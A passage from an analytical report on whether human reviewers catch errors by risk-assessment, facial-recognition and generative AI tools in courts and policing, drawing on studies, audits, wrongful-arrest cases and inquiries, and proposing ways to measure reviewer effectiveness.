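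Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that there were 62 judges, so this group would be about six people. Some of the 62 would look good by luck, so the size of the group is less certain than the finding that most judges had little skill in overriding.

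Some evidence suggests that the better judges made decisions differently. The researchers collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and out-of-state addresses. Adding these details improved a model's predictions of the better judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct before trial.

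This is the best support in these studies for the idea that a judge can improve on a tool by using information it lacks. It is also a reason not to assume that extra information helps, because both groups had facts that the algorithm did not, and most judges did no better with them.

Research on judges without a tool reached similar conclusions. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their inconsistency. Using the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. This is compatible with 90% doing worse than an algorithm, since the 20% is a minimum and a judge can override badly without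 making the same mistake every time.

### Whether the effects are modest

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that AI decision aids have had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This fairly describes the overall totals. Kentucky's release rate hardly changed, Virginia's incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, and Dane County's errors stayed about the same.

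It is less accurate for individual defendants. In Virginia, a one-point difference in the score could shorten a sentence by almost a quarter. Effects like this can cancel out in the total when some defendants get shorter sentences and others get longer ones.

The conclusion also depends on setting aside much of the older research. A 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues pooled observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the review and call this a small reduction, but in a court that locks up 40% of people, it would mean a fall to about 30%. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would mean a fall from 30% to about 27%. The better reason to discount these results is that more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias.

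Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rely heavily on the Dane County trial, which they consider reasonably powered. With 1,891 cases split in half and about 28% of people committing new offences, a trial can reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in that rate. It could easily miss a worthwhile improvement of two or three points, so the null result is good evidence only against a large change.

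Earlier simulations had encouraged people to expect much more. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. They assumed that the algorithm would replace the judge's decision, and they used a more sophisticated model than the points tables in most courts. No field study has tested a strong machine learning model whose advice judges can reject. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that they can't tell whether better technology would change their conclusion. Nearly all their evidence is American, and their search for studies was not exhaustive.

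Their suggestion that the findings should calm fears of automation bias is less well supported. Judges in these studies did not accept every output, but a judge can reject many recommendations and still follow others too readily, as the jump at Virginia's cut-off suggests. The studies also provide little evidence about an officer reviewing a face match, who has no hearing, no defence lawyer and no long experience of making the same decision without software.

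### Oversight or indifference

Judges who often override risk scores may be checking the tool and rejecting its mistakes, or they may be ignoring it and deciding as they always did. Both explanations fit the override rate, but several other results help to distinguish them.

| Result | Are judges ignoring the tool? | Are they catching its errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's sentences jump at the cut-off | No | Doubtful, since people on either side carry similar risk |
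| Kentucky's recommendations change decisions when predictions stay the same | No | Doubtful, since the judges learned nothing new about risk |
| Dane County's commissioners agree with the PSA slightly more often when they see it | Not entirely | No sign of it, since errors did not fall |
| Most bail judges' overrides are no better than random | Can't tell | No, for most judges |
| About a tenth of bail judges beat the algorithm | Can't tell | Yes, for those judges |

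Overall, judges respond to risk assessment tools, especially when the output is a plain recommendation, but most show little ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Virginia judges exercised a different kind of oversight when they were lenient towards young people. They consistently rejected a policy of jailing people for being young, whether or not the prediction was right. A legislature might welcome that or regard it as disobedience, but it involves judgment. Such leniency would not protect a defendant whose score was wrong because somebody had entered another person's convictions.

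Judges' willingness to override also depends on how close they are to an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Neither spotting the tool's errors nor ignoring the tool would explain this change, because the errors don't become rarer before an election and a judge who ignored the tool would have no reason to start following it.

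Pretrial misconduct changed little during those periods, so the extra detentions seem to have prevented few crimes or missed court dates. This complicates the case against overrides, because it suggests that the judges' usual decisions to release some of those high-risk defendants may have done little harm, even if those decisions were not skilful.

The decline in use is the hardest result to interpret. Ashley Spalding, a policy researcher quoted in The Intercept, saw Kentucky judges overriding the tool's findings as the reform's effects faded. The judges may have returned to old habits without much thought, or, like judges in Virginia, they may have found that the score added little to what they already knew. Case records show only that decisions moved away from the recommendations, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a judge who had tested the score against experience from one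 who had stopped reading it.

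## Records of how police and prison staff use tools

Researchers can use court records to study when judges depart from risk scores, but police and prison staff make most of their decisions without a hearing. The evidence about them therefore comes mainly from usage figures, observation and interviews. Some of the best-known usage figures are for two Spanish risk tools, one for police and one for prisons.

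### VioGén and the 95%

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a standard questionnaire with her answers, and the software calculates a risk level. San Martín Segura (2023) classes the calculation as actuarial, meaning that it applies statistics from past cases. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), the psychologist in charge of VioGén calls it a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to answers that studies have linked to repeat violence. He declined to disclose the exact formula.

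The officer then chooses protection measures that match the risk level. At the lowest levels, police discreetly check on the woman from time to time. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house.

Officers can raise the risk level by hand if they think the woman is in more danger. In a 2014 study that AlgorithmWatch cites, they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials gave the same figure ten years later in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The acceptance rate may have stayed the same, or the officials may have been repeating an old number.

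The 95% agreement rate doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed VioGén's results. As with the agreement rates in British data protection guidance, officers could reach that figure by hardly reading the results, or by checking them carefully and finding that VioGén was usually right. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, infers from the figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that a decision about a woman's protection is "being left to an algorithm", but the figure doesn't establish this.

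The officer also enters the answers that VioGén uses to calculate the score. If she is worried about a woman, she can record an ambiguous threat as a serious one, and VioGén may then give a higher risk level without any override. The figures would count this as the officer accepting the tool's score, although her own judgment decided it.

A text by Eticas, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, offers a better clue. Eticas reports that officers raised the risk score in the other 5% of cases, and that they do so less often when they feel overworked. Women who report abuse on a busy night are unlikely to be safer than other women, so fewer increases would suggest that officers were checking the scores less. The ministry could test this by comparing changes to scores with staffing on each shift. Eticas had no access to the ministry's databases, and it acknowledges that its sample of victims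 and lawyers was not representative.

### Deaths after a low score

A 2017 study by the psychologist in charge of VioGén and his team found that the tool's AUC was between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The study was not independent, but Juanjo Medina, a criminologist at the University of Manchester who has compared such tools, considered VioGén among the best available. Even so, about 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those at "low" risk reported further harm, according to Spanish government figures in The Star.

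By the time of that investigation, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A later ABC News report gives the number as 274. A judicial review of 98 of the killings found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk.

The 55 deaths are a serious reason to examine the system, but they don't show how often VioGén or the officers were wrong. Suppose 90,000 women have low scores and 1 in 10,000 of them is killed, while 10,000 women have high scores and 6 in 10,000 are killed. Nine of the 15 deaths would be among women with low scores, even though women with high scores are six times as likely to be killed. Also, if police guard a woman with a high score and nobody attacks her, her case looks like a false alarm even if the guard saved her life.

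To judge the officers, a researcher would need to know what information the officers had when they accepted each score. They arguably should have raised the risk level if, for example, a neighbour had told them about a threat that the questionnaire didn't cover, but they had little reason to raise it without such information.

Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times from 2018. The ministry did not accept, so in 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation. Of the women interviewed for the audit, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk score.

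According to an elDiario.es report in the AI Incident Database, the ministry dismissed the audit because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had made more than five million assessments. The ministry is right that 31 interviews can't support national percentages. But the 95% figure didn't come from those interviews, and the ministry could have settled much of the argument by letting outsiders analyse its records.

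### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, uses 43 risk factors in five categories, including education, history of violence, and mental health or addiction, according to Euronews (2024). It was first used for prisoners such as murderers and sex offenders, and later for the general prison population. By 2022 it directly affected about 7,713 people.

Justice professionals make the final decision about parole and can disagree with RisCanvi. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluation seems to match the tool's in the great majority of cases. This is less precise than the figure for VioGén and doesn't show whether staff more often raise or lower the risk level.

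Agreement between professionals and the tool is especially hard to interpret here. In the Catalan experiment, some professionals told researchers that they adjust individual items until the score matches their own view. Others may change their minds after seeing the score, and a log would look the same in both cases.

The Catalan justice department commissioned an external audit of RisCanvi in 2023. The department told Ara that the audit found "a robust predictive capacity", comparable to that of similar instruments abroad. Government sources put RisCanvi's success rate at 75% to 80%. An accuracy figure like this means little without the reoffending rate.

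Eticas concluded the opposite in *Automating (In)Justice*, judging RisCanvi neither reliable nor fair enough. It interviewed people inside and outside the prison system and compared RisCanvi's risk factors with public data on prisoners and reoffending. Public statistics are a weak test of accuracy unless they link each prisoner's score to what he did later. The interviews may be more useful, since Eticas also found that psychologists and lawyers who use RisCanvi often don't fully understand how it works. Staff who don't know what goes into a score will struggle to tell when it omits something important. But neither audit's verdict on the tool shows how many wrong scores staff catch.

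### Watching officers respond to live alerts

An observer can see how a reviewer reached a decision, which a log usually doesn't record. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six of the force's ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Researchers joined officers in the control rooms and talked to officers on the street. The research had outside funding, and the force chose not to use its right of reply.

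The system sent an alert when a passer-by's face scored at least 0.55 for similarity to a photograph on the watchlist. Officers in the control room compared the two pictures and, if they thought the match was credible, radioed a description to colleagues, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

| | First two observed trials | Last four | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 5 | 37 | 42 |
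| Officers rejected the match | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Officers lost the person in the crowd | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 0 | 8 | 8 |

*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that four out of five people whom the system identified were innocent, and that the force had attacked the findings. The study doesn't quite support the first claim because, although only 8 of the 42 alerts proved right, nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected alerts or the four whom officers lost. Among the people police stopped, 14 of 22 matches (64%) were wrong.

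Officers caught at most 53% of the wrong alerts. That figure assumes that all 16 alerts they rejected were wrong, which would bring the total number of wrong alerts to at least 30. They acted on all of the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. In the first two trials they caught none of the five wrong alerts, and in the last four they caught at most 16 of 25, or 64%. Fussey and Murray noticed that officers became more confident in their own judgment over time, although the locations, watchlists and equipment also changed.

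A higher threshold might have worked better than the officers did. In the last four trials, all nine wrong stops came from alerts that scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct stops came from alerts that scored 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would have left seven alerts in the analysis, six of them correct and one that officers rejected. The numbers are small, and a good threshold is easy to pick after seeing the results, but they suggest that an agency can sometimes prevent errors more reliably by changing the tool's settings than by asking staff to catch them.

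### A presumption to intervene

Officers were told at briefings never to rely on an alert alone. At two of the briefings, they also heard that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist, or that it was very accurate "despite misinformation".

The officers also had little time, because a person could disappear into the crowd while they compared the photographs. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description before they had decided whether the match was credible. Each time, somebody tried to stop the person, even when the control room eventually rejected the match. At one trial, officers adopted a policy of intervening whenever control room staff disagreed about a match. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

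In the last trial, officers on the street had handheld devices that showed them the same alerts, along with weaker matches that scored below the threshold. The force intended this partly as a second check. But the street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, and they frequently overruled the control room when it rejected one. On at least five occasions, their decision led to a stop. Two of the people stopped were on the watchlist and three were not.

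A second reviewer reduces wrong stops only if either reviewer can prevent a stop, as the EU's two-person rule intends. In London, either reviewer could cause a stop, so adding a second reviewer made wrong stops more likely. A log that recorded only whether a human had approved each stop would not have shown this.

Reviewers who wanted to wait were also sometimes wrong. During one trial in Soho, an officer was concluding that two faces were too far apart in age, but his colleague had already left the van and stopped the person. That was the only match police confirmed as correct that day.

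### Live face recognition since the trials

Observation worked in 2018 partly because the system made so many errors. Wrong alerts are now much rarer. At the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 rate of about 0.5%, researchers who watched another 42 alerts would probably see no errors.

Statewatch reports that every force in England and Wales will soon have live facial recognition software from Corsight. The law has changed less than police practice. Fussey and Murray thought it highly possible that a court would find the trials unlawful, partly because no law explicitly authorised them. The Home Office published a consultation on a legal framework in December 2025. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) responded in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*. The government is due to introduce legislation later in 2026.

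### What professionals told PROBabLE Futures

PROBabLE Futures mapped 70 AI tools in England and Wales and asked people in the justice system about using them. In its June 2026 report, the project concluded that the human in the loop often exists in name only and gives false assurance, according to Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026). This is the broadest recent claim about human oversight in British criminal justice.

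The project's interviews ran from May 2025 to January 2026. By the time of their interim report, Taka and colleagues had interviewed 16 people, three of them twice. Nine were police officers from seven forces, two were legal practitioners, two worked in industry and three were from regulators or oversight bodies. Some of the people they approached refused or didn't reply, and a couple withdrew. The full report by Lawal and colleagues covers professionals from policing, prosecution, the Bar, government, oversight bodies and technology companies, so the final sample may be larger.

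The number of tools is a count, but the claim about human oversight is a judgment that draws on interviews. Interviewees can reliably describe a reviewer's working conditions, such as how many outputs she gets in a shift or whether she can open the original recording. They are a poor source on how many errors she misses, as with the Home Office's interviews of asylum staff, so the word "often" shouldn't be read as a percentage. The finding is still useful because it comes partly from people inside the system who have little reason to call their own safeguards ineffective.

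The report also warns that people may stop checking a tool that is almost always right. This is a prediction, though a reasonable one. Laboratory experiments support part of it, since participants missed more errors when errors were rare, but those participants were still looking. Better training in spotting errors won't help a detective who no longer opens the recording. An agency could distinguish missed errors from skipped checks fairly easily by recording whether reviewers open the source material and for how long.

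### When one tool feeds another

Taka and colleagues give examples of tools whose outputs become inputs for other tools. One tool might transcribe an interview and another summarise the transcript. Another chain extracts topics from hate speech and adds them to a profile of an offender. The June report warns that each stage can repeat errors from the one before and make them worse.

Suppose an interview contains 1,000 facts, and the transcription tool gets 20 of them wrong. A second tool rewrites the transcript as a report and distorts 5% of the 980 facts that were right, which adds 49 errors. A perfectly careful officer who checks the report against the transcript will catch all 49 but miss the original 20, because the report repeats them from the transcript. To find those, she would have to listen to the audio, and the tools were meant to make that unnecessary.

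The second tool could also reduce errors, by leaving out a garbled sentence or correcting it from context. Researchers don't yet know whether errors compound as information passes through several AI stages, according to Police Professional's *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*. The June report therefore recommends new research into these chains.

*Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that in one early trial, AI reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours. An officer can check the clips the tool selects, but to find out what it missed, she would have to watch the rest of the footage. If she accepts every clip, the record of her decisions will show no errors, even if the tool skipped footage that would have cleared the suspect.

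*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), from the same project, identifies 15 police tasks that language models could perform, 17 risks, and more than 40 examples of how these could affect a case. The list is based on reasoning about the legal system of England and Wales, so it shows where to look for damaging errors but does not estimate how common they are. Taka gave Statewatch one example, in which a tool adds something to a witness statement and makes a weak case look stronger. A prosecutor might then charge somebody whose case should have ended there, even after reviewing the file carefully, because the file contains the altered statement.

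The government has said that by 2027 it plans to have every force using AI to go through evidence and produce summaries of it. Thorne reports in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that forces have since been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. Alex Murray, who heads the national PoliceAI centre, said forces must slow down and have the systems properly assessed first.

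## Cases in which human checks missed an error

Case reports start from a known error, so a reader can trace it back through everyone who could have stopped it. They can show how a human check failed but not how often checks fail, because an officer who rejects a wrong face match or deletes a false statement rarely records doing so.

### An arrest in St. Louis

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reconstructs one wrongful arrest from court records and police video. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. He suffered a brain injury and told police he remembered almost nothing. After months without a suspect, a detective used an AI tool to search more than 250,000 custody photographs for a match to a blurry still of one attacker. A hood and a surgical mask hid much of the man's face. The tool returned several candidates,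 including Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent link to the scene.

The detective should have been more cautious, because the tool's manual specified a high-quality picture and the city's policy included a warning to officers not to base any decision on the results alone.

The only further check was a photo line-up in August 2021, in which officers showed Feldman six photographs. He discarded Gatlin's and pointed to another man. The detectives did not immediately accept his choice, and he brought Gatlin's photograph back because he was unsure. A detective asked him about the attacker's complexion and clothing, then encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin, and the detective had him circle and sign the photograph. A third officer was there to run the line-up impartially, but a judge later found that the detective had interfered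 and suggested which photograph showed the suspect.

Feldman's statement was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint. The complaint said that Gatlin "has been identified", without explaining how. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

His public defender, Brooke Lima, doubted the case against him because he owned a truck and rarely took trains. The police report mentioned the line-up video, but it emerged only months after the arrest, when an officer referred to it in a deposition. In February 2024 the judge watched it and immediately excluded the identification. Prosecutors had no other evidence and dropped the charges the following month.

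### Line-ups built from a tool's candidate

Even a properly run line-up would have been weak evidence against Gatlin. Police usually find a suspect through something other than his face, such as a fingerprint, so an innocent suspect is no more likely to look like the culprit than the other men in the line-up are. But a face matching tool selects people because they look like the culprit. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that police may therefore unknowingly "trick" a witness into picking the tool's candidate.

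Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If police thought beforehand that the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent, her choice raises the probability of guilt to 86%. But if the innocent suspect would be a lookalike the tool found, whom she would pick 50% of the time, her choice raises the probability only to 55%. A better memory may not help, because the more clearly she remembers the culprit's face, the more readily she may pick someone who looks similar.

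An officer who compares the two photographs himself has the same problem. To check the match independently, he needs evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as an alibi, a phone's location or a fingerprint.

### Other wrongful arrests

After a theft of watches in Detroit, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of photographs that a facial recognition tool had returned. In a deposition, she described how his facial hair, lips and cheeks matched the thief's. She was wrong, and police arrested Williams partly because of her finding. Specialist examiners do better than passport officers in laboratory tests, but they still make mistakes. The state police told The Washington Post that they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead, but this safeguard fails if investigators treat the examiner's opinion as the corroboration. Detroit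 paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant.

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in 2019 even though they already had DNA and fingerprints from the scene that pointed to somebody else. The town later settled Parks's lawsuit for $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

In Miami, a facial recognition tool correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video, but he was cashing a legitimate $1,500 check. Police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 check at the same branch that day, and a bank investigator had sent them the wrong clip. Vernau spent three days in jail in July 2024. His lawyer said that police never checked the time of the transaction, which would have revealed the mistake. A test that measured only whether officers reject wrong faces would not detect this failure,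 because the match was correct.

### Counting departments and arrests

The Washington Post also reviewed how police departments followed up on matches. It identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 of those departments weren't detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23 departments (65%) had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly against their own policies.

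The 65% is a share of departments, not of arrests. It also excludes the 17 unclear departments. With them included, the share would be 38% (15 of 40) if all 17 had corroborated their matches and 80% (32 of 40) if none had.

An uncorroborated match can still be correct. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made arrests based on uncorroborated matches in four cases. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending at the time. The review therefore shows that officers skipped a required check, but not how many wrong matches they accepted. Some files suggest that officers saw little need to check, including a report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

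The newspaper knew of eight wrongful arrests, seven of them of Black people. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists more, including two from the summer of 2025. The ACLU represented Williams and campaigns against the technology. Even a complete list would not give an error rate, because it would leave out the wrong candidates that officers rejected. Officers who arrested 12 wrong candidates would have caught 98.8% of the errors if they had seen 1,000 such candidates, but only 40% if they had seen 20.

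The list is probably incomplete. Few departments keep records of their searches, and only seven states have a law that explicitly requires police or prosecutors to disclose them. The Online Journalism Awards' summary of the investigation, *Arrested by AI*, adds that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. An innocent person who accepted a plea deal without knowing about the match might never appear on any list.

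### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police recommended keeping Maccabi Tel Aviv fans away from the Israeli club's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, agreed.

Two official inquiries later examined the evidence. The chief inspector of constabulary set out his preliminary findings in a letter to the home secretary (Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). MPs published theirs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

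| Date | What police did | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Briefed the safety group orally about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam | One discrepancy, about burned flags |
| 10 October | Sent the group's chair a letter justifying a ban | False claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 October | Gave a second oral briefing, after which the group advised a ban | The briefing did not repeat the letter's errors |
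| 24 October | Gave the group a written report for a fresh look at the decision | More false claims, including an invented match |
| 1 December | The chief constable told MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" | It came from Microsoft Copilot |
| 6 January 2026 | He told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search | The same |
| 12 January | He wrote to MPs to correct his evidence | |

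According to the written report, Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The group advised the ban eight days before it received the report, so the invented match can't have caused the original decision. But the match was part of the case for keeping the ban, and other AI-generated claims may have influenced the original decision. Cooke traced only the West Ham match to Copilot, but the Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot.

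Several people could have caught the errors. A staff member researched the intelligence, a commander wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence unit, which should have validated it. The UK Football Policing Unit reviewed the force's intelligence, but its review is dated 21 October, before police submitted the written report. The safety group asked for a clearer rationale after the first briefing, but MPs concluded that it had not challenged the police enough, partly because members did not want to second-guess a partner organisation.

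Checking these claims required no technical skill. Anyone could have looked up West Ham's past matches. The force already had official Dutch reports that contradicted its account of Amsterdam. The written report described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river, while the Dutch reports described one Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, with officers too readily accepting evidence that fitted what they already believed about the fans. This would help to explain why nobody questioned Copilot's answers, but it also makes the AI less central to the case, because a force that checked its facts poorly would have let false claims through whatever their source. For instance, the force's report claimed that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, which the chief constable later called a "professional assumption".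 Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200.

The errors came to light because somebody leaked the written report and *The Sunday Times* asked Dutch police about it. MPs then asked the chief constable about the West Ham match and received two wrong explanations. They accepted that he had not intentionally misled them, since nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised his "lack of professional curiosity". The inspectors interviewed 20 people and gathered about 200 documents. An ordinary intelligence report on a suspected burglar would not get this much scrutiny, so a similar error in one could easily go unnoticed.

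The force had not authorised AI at the time and was still considering whether to allow it, according to a Commons statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Rules for checking approved tools offer little protection when staff use unapproved ones.

Before the force had admitted using Copilot, Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, warned police in *A New Year's resolution for AI* against blaming the technology. He was concerned that the public would think police were passing responsibility to a machine. The official investigation has focused on people. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, announced that the former chief constable, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It was investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI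 searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation is continuing and may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

### The 2026 pause

Accounts differ on how widely the later pause on some police uses of AI applied. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* describes an order to forces across England and Wales. Rzeczpospolita's *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*, also based on the *Financial Times*, reports that PoliceAI's Alex Murray told "some" forces to stop using AI to turn interview records into statements. It adds that he had concerns about AI-generated lists of the evidence that police must disclose to the defence. The narrower account is probably right, since IBTimes UK also reports that Murray intervened in some cases.

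When asked, Murray said he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. This is only mildly reassuring, because an undetected error can't cause a prosecution to collapse.

Murray wants these tools to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", a standard familiar from juries that doesn't set a limit on how many false sentences are acceptable in 1,000 statements. He also said that every force has a good policy on Copilot, under which staff are instructed to "Check everything that it produces". If he were confident that this instruction worked, he would have had less reason to stop forces from using AI to draft statements.

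An instruction to check everything also does not specify what staff should check it against. Thorne points out that reading a document and finding it plausible is a weaker safeguard than comparing it with the original evidence. The senior officers who approved the West Midlands report could have found it plausible without making that comparison.

### Allegations in Derbyshire

Two separate investigations concern detectives in Derbyshire, and neither has established wrongdoing. In June 2026 it emerged that Derbyshire police had opened a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. The force removed the officer from operational duties. Henrys reported in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* that the Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams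 and courts that might be affected.

Thorne writes that several rape convictions are under review. The detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork that would influence charging decisions, but nobody has brought charges. If the allegation is true, the failure would differ from the one in Birmingham, because human oversight depends on a reviewer who wants to find errors, and an officer who had asked for a slanted document would have no reason to correct it.

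The other investigation, run by the IOPC, concerns a detective who allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, manage risk and justify decisions, and allegedly entered sensitive case data (IOPC, 2026). Derbyshire had authorised Copilot in May 2025 on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the force referred the case in June and the IOPC began its investigation in August.

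HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the case concerns a detective chief inspector's decision logs. Officers record their reasons in these logs at each stage of an investigation, and defence lawyers may examine them. If a chatbot wrote the reasons, someone auditing the log could mistake them for evidence of human judgment.

In October 2026 the IOPC (2026) said it was conducting two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI. It also warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct by accident if they did not know the rules, and urged forces to give staff practical training in using AI. It knew of other cases that forces had handled without referring them, so its caseload doesn't show the total number of cases.

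## How to test human oversight in a working system

An agency has to test its reviewers at work to learn how many errors they miss, and few agencies have tried this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, reports that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or stays conceptual. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but lack the substance. It calls for organisations to explicitly test what their reviewers can do.

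Sargeant found no UK evaluation of whether oversight is effective, calibrated or sustainable. An agency can measure all three.

### Effective: errors before and after review

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no outputs, such as "these two photographs show the same person". Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* her false override rate. Overriding a wrong output corrects it, and overriding a right one creates an error. After review, the share of wrong answers is

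*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The term *e*(1 − *d*) represents the errors she missed, and (1 − *e*)*f* represents the errors she added. Without her the share would be *e*, so review reduces errors only if *e* × *d*, the errors she corrected, is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Two reviewers each see 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and each overrides 800:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
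| Wrong outputs overridden | 700 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Right outputs overridden | 100 of 9,000 | 720 of 9,000 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 8% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 8% |
| Errors left after review | 400 | 1,640 |

Reviewer A removes 60% of the errors. Reviewer B leaves 640 more errors than if nobody had checked, because she is as likely to override a correct output as a wrong one. The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to publish how often staff override a tool, but that figure would be 8% for both reviewers.

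The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. She reduces total errors only if her detection rate (the share of wrong outputs she overrides) is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times her false override rate (the share of right outputs she overrides), where *e* is the tool's error rate. That multiple is 9 if the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and 99 if it is wrong in 1%. With the second tool, a reviewer who overrides just 1% of right outputs would need to catch 99% of the wrong ones to break even.

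This treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Accepting a wrong face match can put somebody in jail, while rejecting a right one usually means police lose a lead. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend weighting errors by the harm they do. If accepting a wrong match is *w* times as bad as rejecting a right one, review is worthwhile when *w* × *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. Suppose *w* is 10, the tool is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of right matches. She now does more good than harm if she catches at least half of the wrong ones. The agency should choose *w* publicly before it sees any results, because otherwise it could pick a weight that makes almost any reviewer look useful.

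Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked figures in AI drafts. It counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so full checks saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective (27 minutes out of 600). The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but a police force can use the same calculation. Jason Vernau spent three days in jail because of the false lead in Miami. Even if an hour in jail counts for no more than an hour of staff time, a 27-minute check that would catch such an error is worthwhile once 0.6% of cases contain one.

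### Calibrated: checking where the tool is weak

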